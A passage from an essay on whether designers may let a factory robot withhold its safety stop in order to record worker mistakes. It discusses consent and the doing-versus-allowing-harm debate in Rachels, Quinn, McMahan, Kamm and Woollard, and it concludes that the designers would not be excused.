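The usual answer is to ask for consent in advance, but a worker who knows that the robot may withhold its stop will either take more care than usual, which spoils the data, or forget and rely on protection that isn't there. Drivers in the 100-car study seemed to get used to the equipment within an hour, so people can consent to a study and then behave naturally, but those drivers had agreed only to being filmed.

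She may also find it hard to refuse her employer. The National Academies, which sponsored SHRP 2, handled this kind of pressure on teenage drivers well. Staff asked each teenager in private whether they really wanted to take part, and if not, told the parent that the car was incompatible with the equipment. A factory could protect reluctant workers in the same way, but it would still not have asked the colleague at the next bench for consent.

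The robot may also copy the mistake, as behaviour cloning does when mistakes are unlabelled, or forget the lesson, as Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent did. Engineers can prevent both by writing the lesson into a fixed rule that blocks the reach, but the robot at the press could already block the reach before the trial.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Another defence is that the worker moves her own hand, so the robot only fails to stop her and does not hurt anybody. Many people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the dispute. The philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in to do the same, finds the boy unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith, and concluded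 that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Warren Quinn replied that the distinction affects how strong a reason is needed to justify an act. An unjustified failure to save somebody can still be as bad as an unjustified killing. On this view, the designers would need a weaker reason to let the injury happen than to cause it, but they would still need a reason.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the robot does harm or merely allows it. Jeff McMahan considers people who remove a protection, such as the net under somebody jumping from a burning building. He thinks they merely allow harm if they provided the protection themselves and it either needs further effort to work or has not yet begun to work. A robot that withholds its own stop seems to meet these conditions. However, the factory bought the stop and the worker relies on it, so the designers may no longer be entitled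 to withhold it.

Quinn's own test supports the opposite conclusion. He imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it runs over somebody tied to the track, but lets it go on because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn says the passenger kills the person on the track, because the train is acting for him. Designers who let the arm keep moving because they want the recording are in much the same position, especially if the arm's motors add to the worker's push.

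Both tests are about people. Frances Kamm argues that reasons based on the victim's moral status also apply to machines, but that reasons based on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences. Fiona Woollard thinks that the responsibility of designers and users depends partly on conventions that society has yet to settle. At the press, though, people decided beforehand when the robot should withhold its stop, so they cannot claim that the machine made that choice.

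The distinction matters most when preventing harm would demand a lot, as when a rescuer would have to risk their own life. It does little to excuse the designers, because stopping the arm takes ten seconds of a worker's time. Jones could have lifted the boy out of the water almost as easily, and he would be no less to blame if he had left the boy there because he wanted to film what happened.
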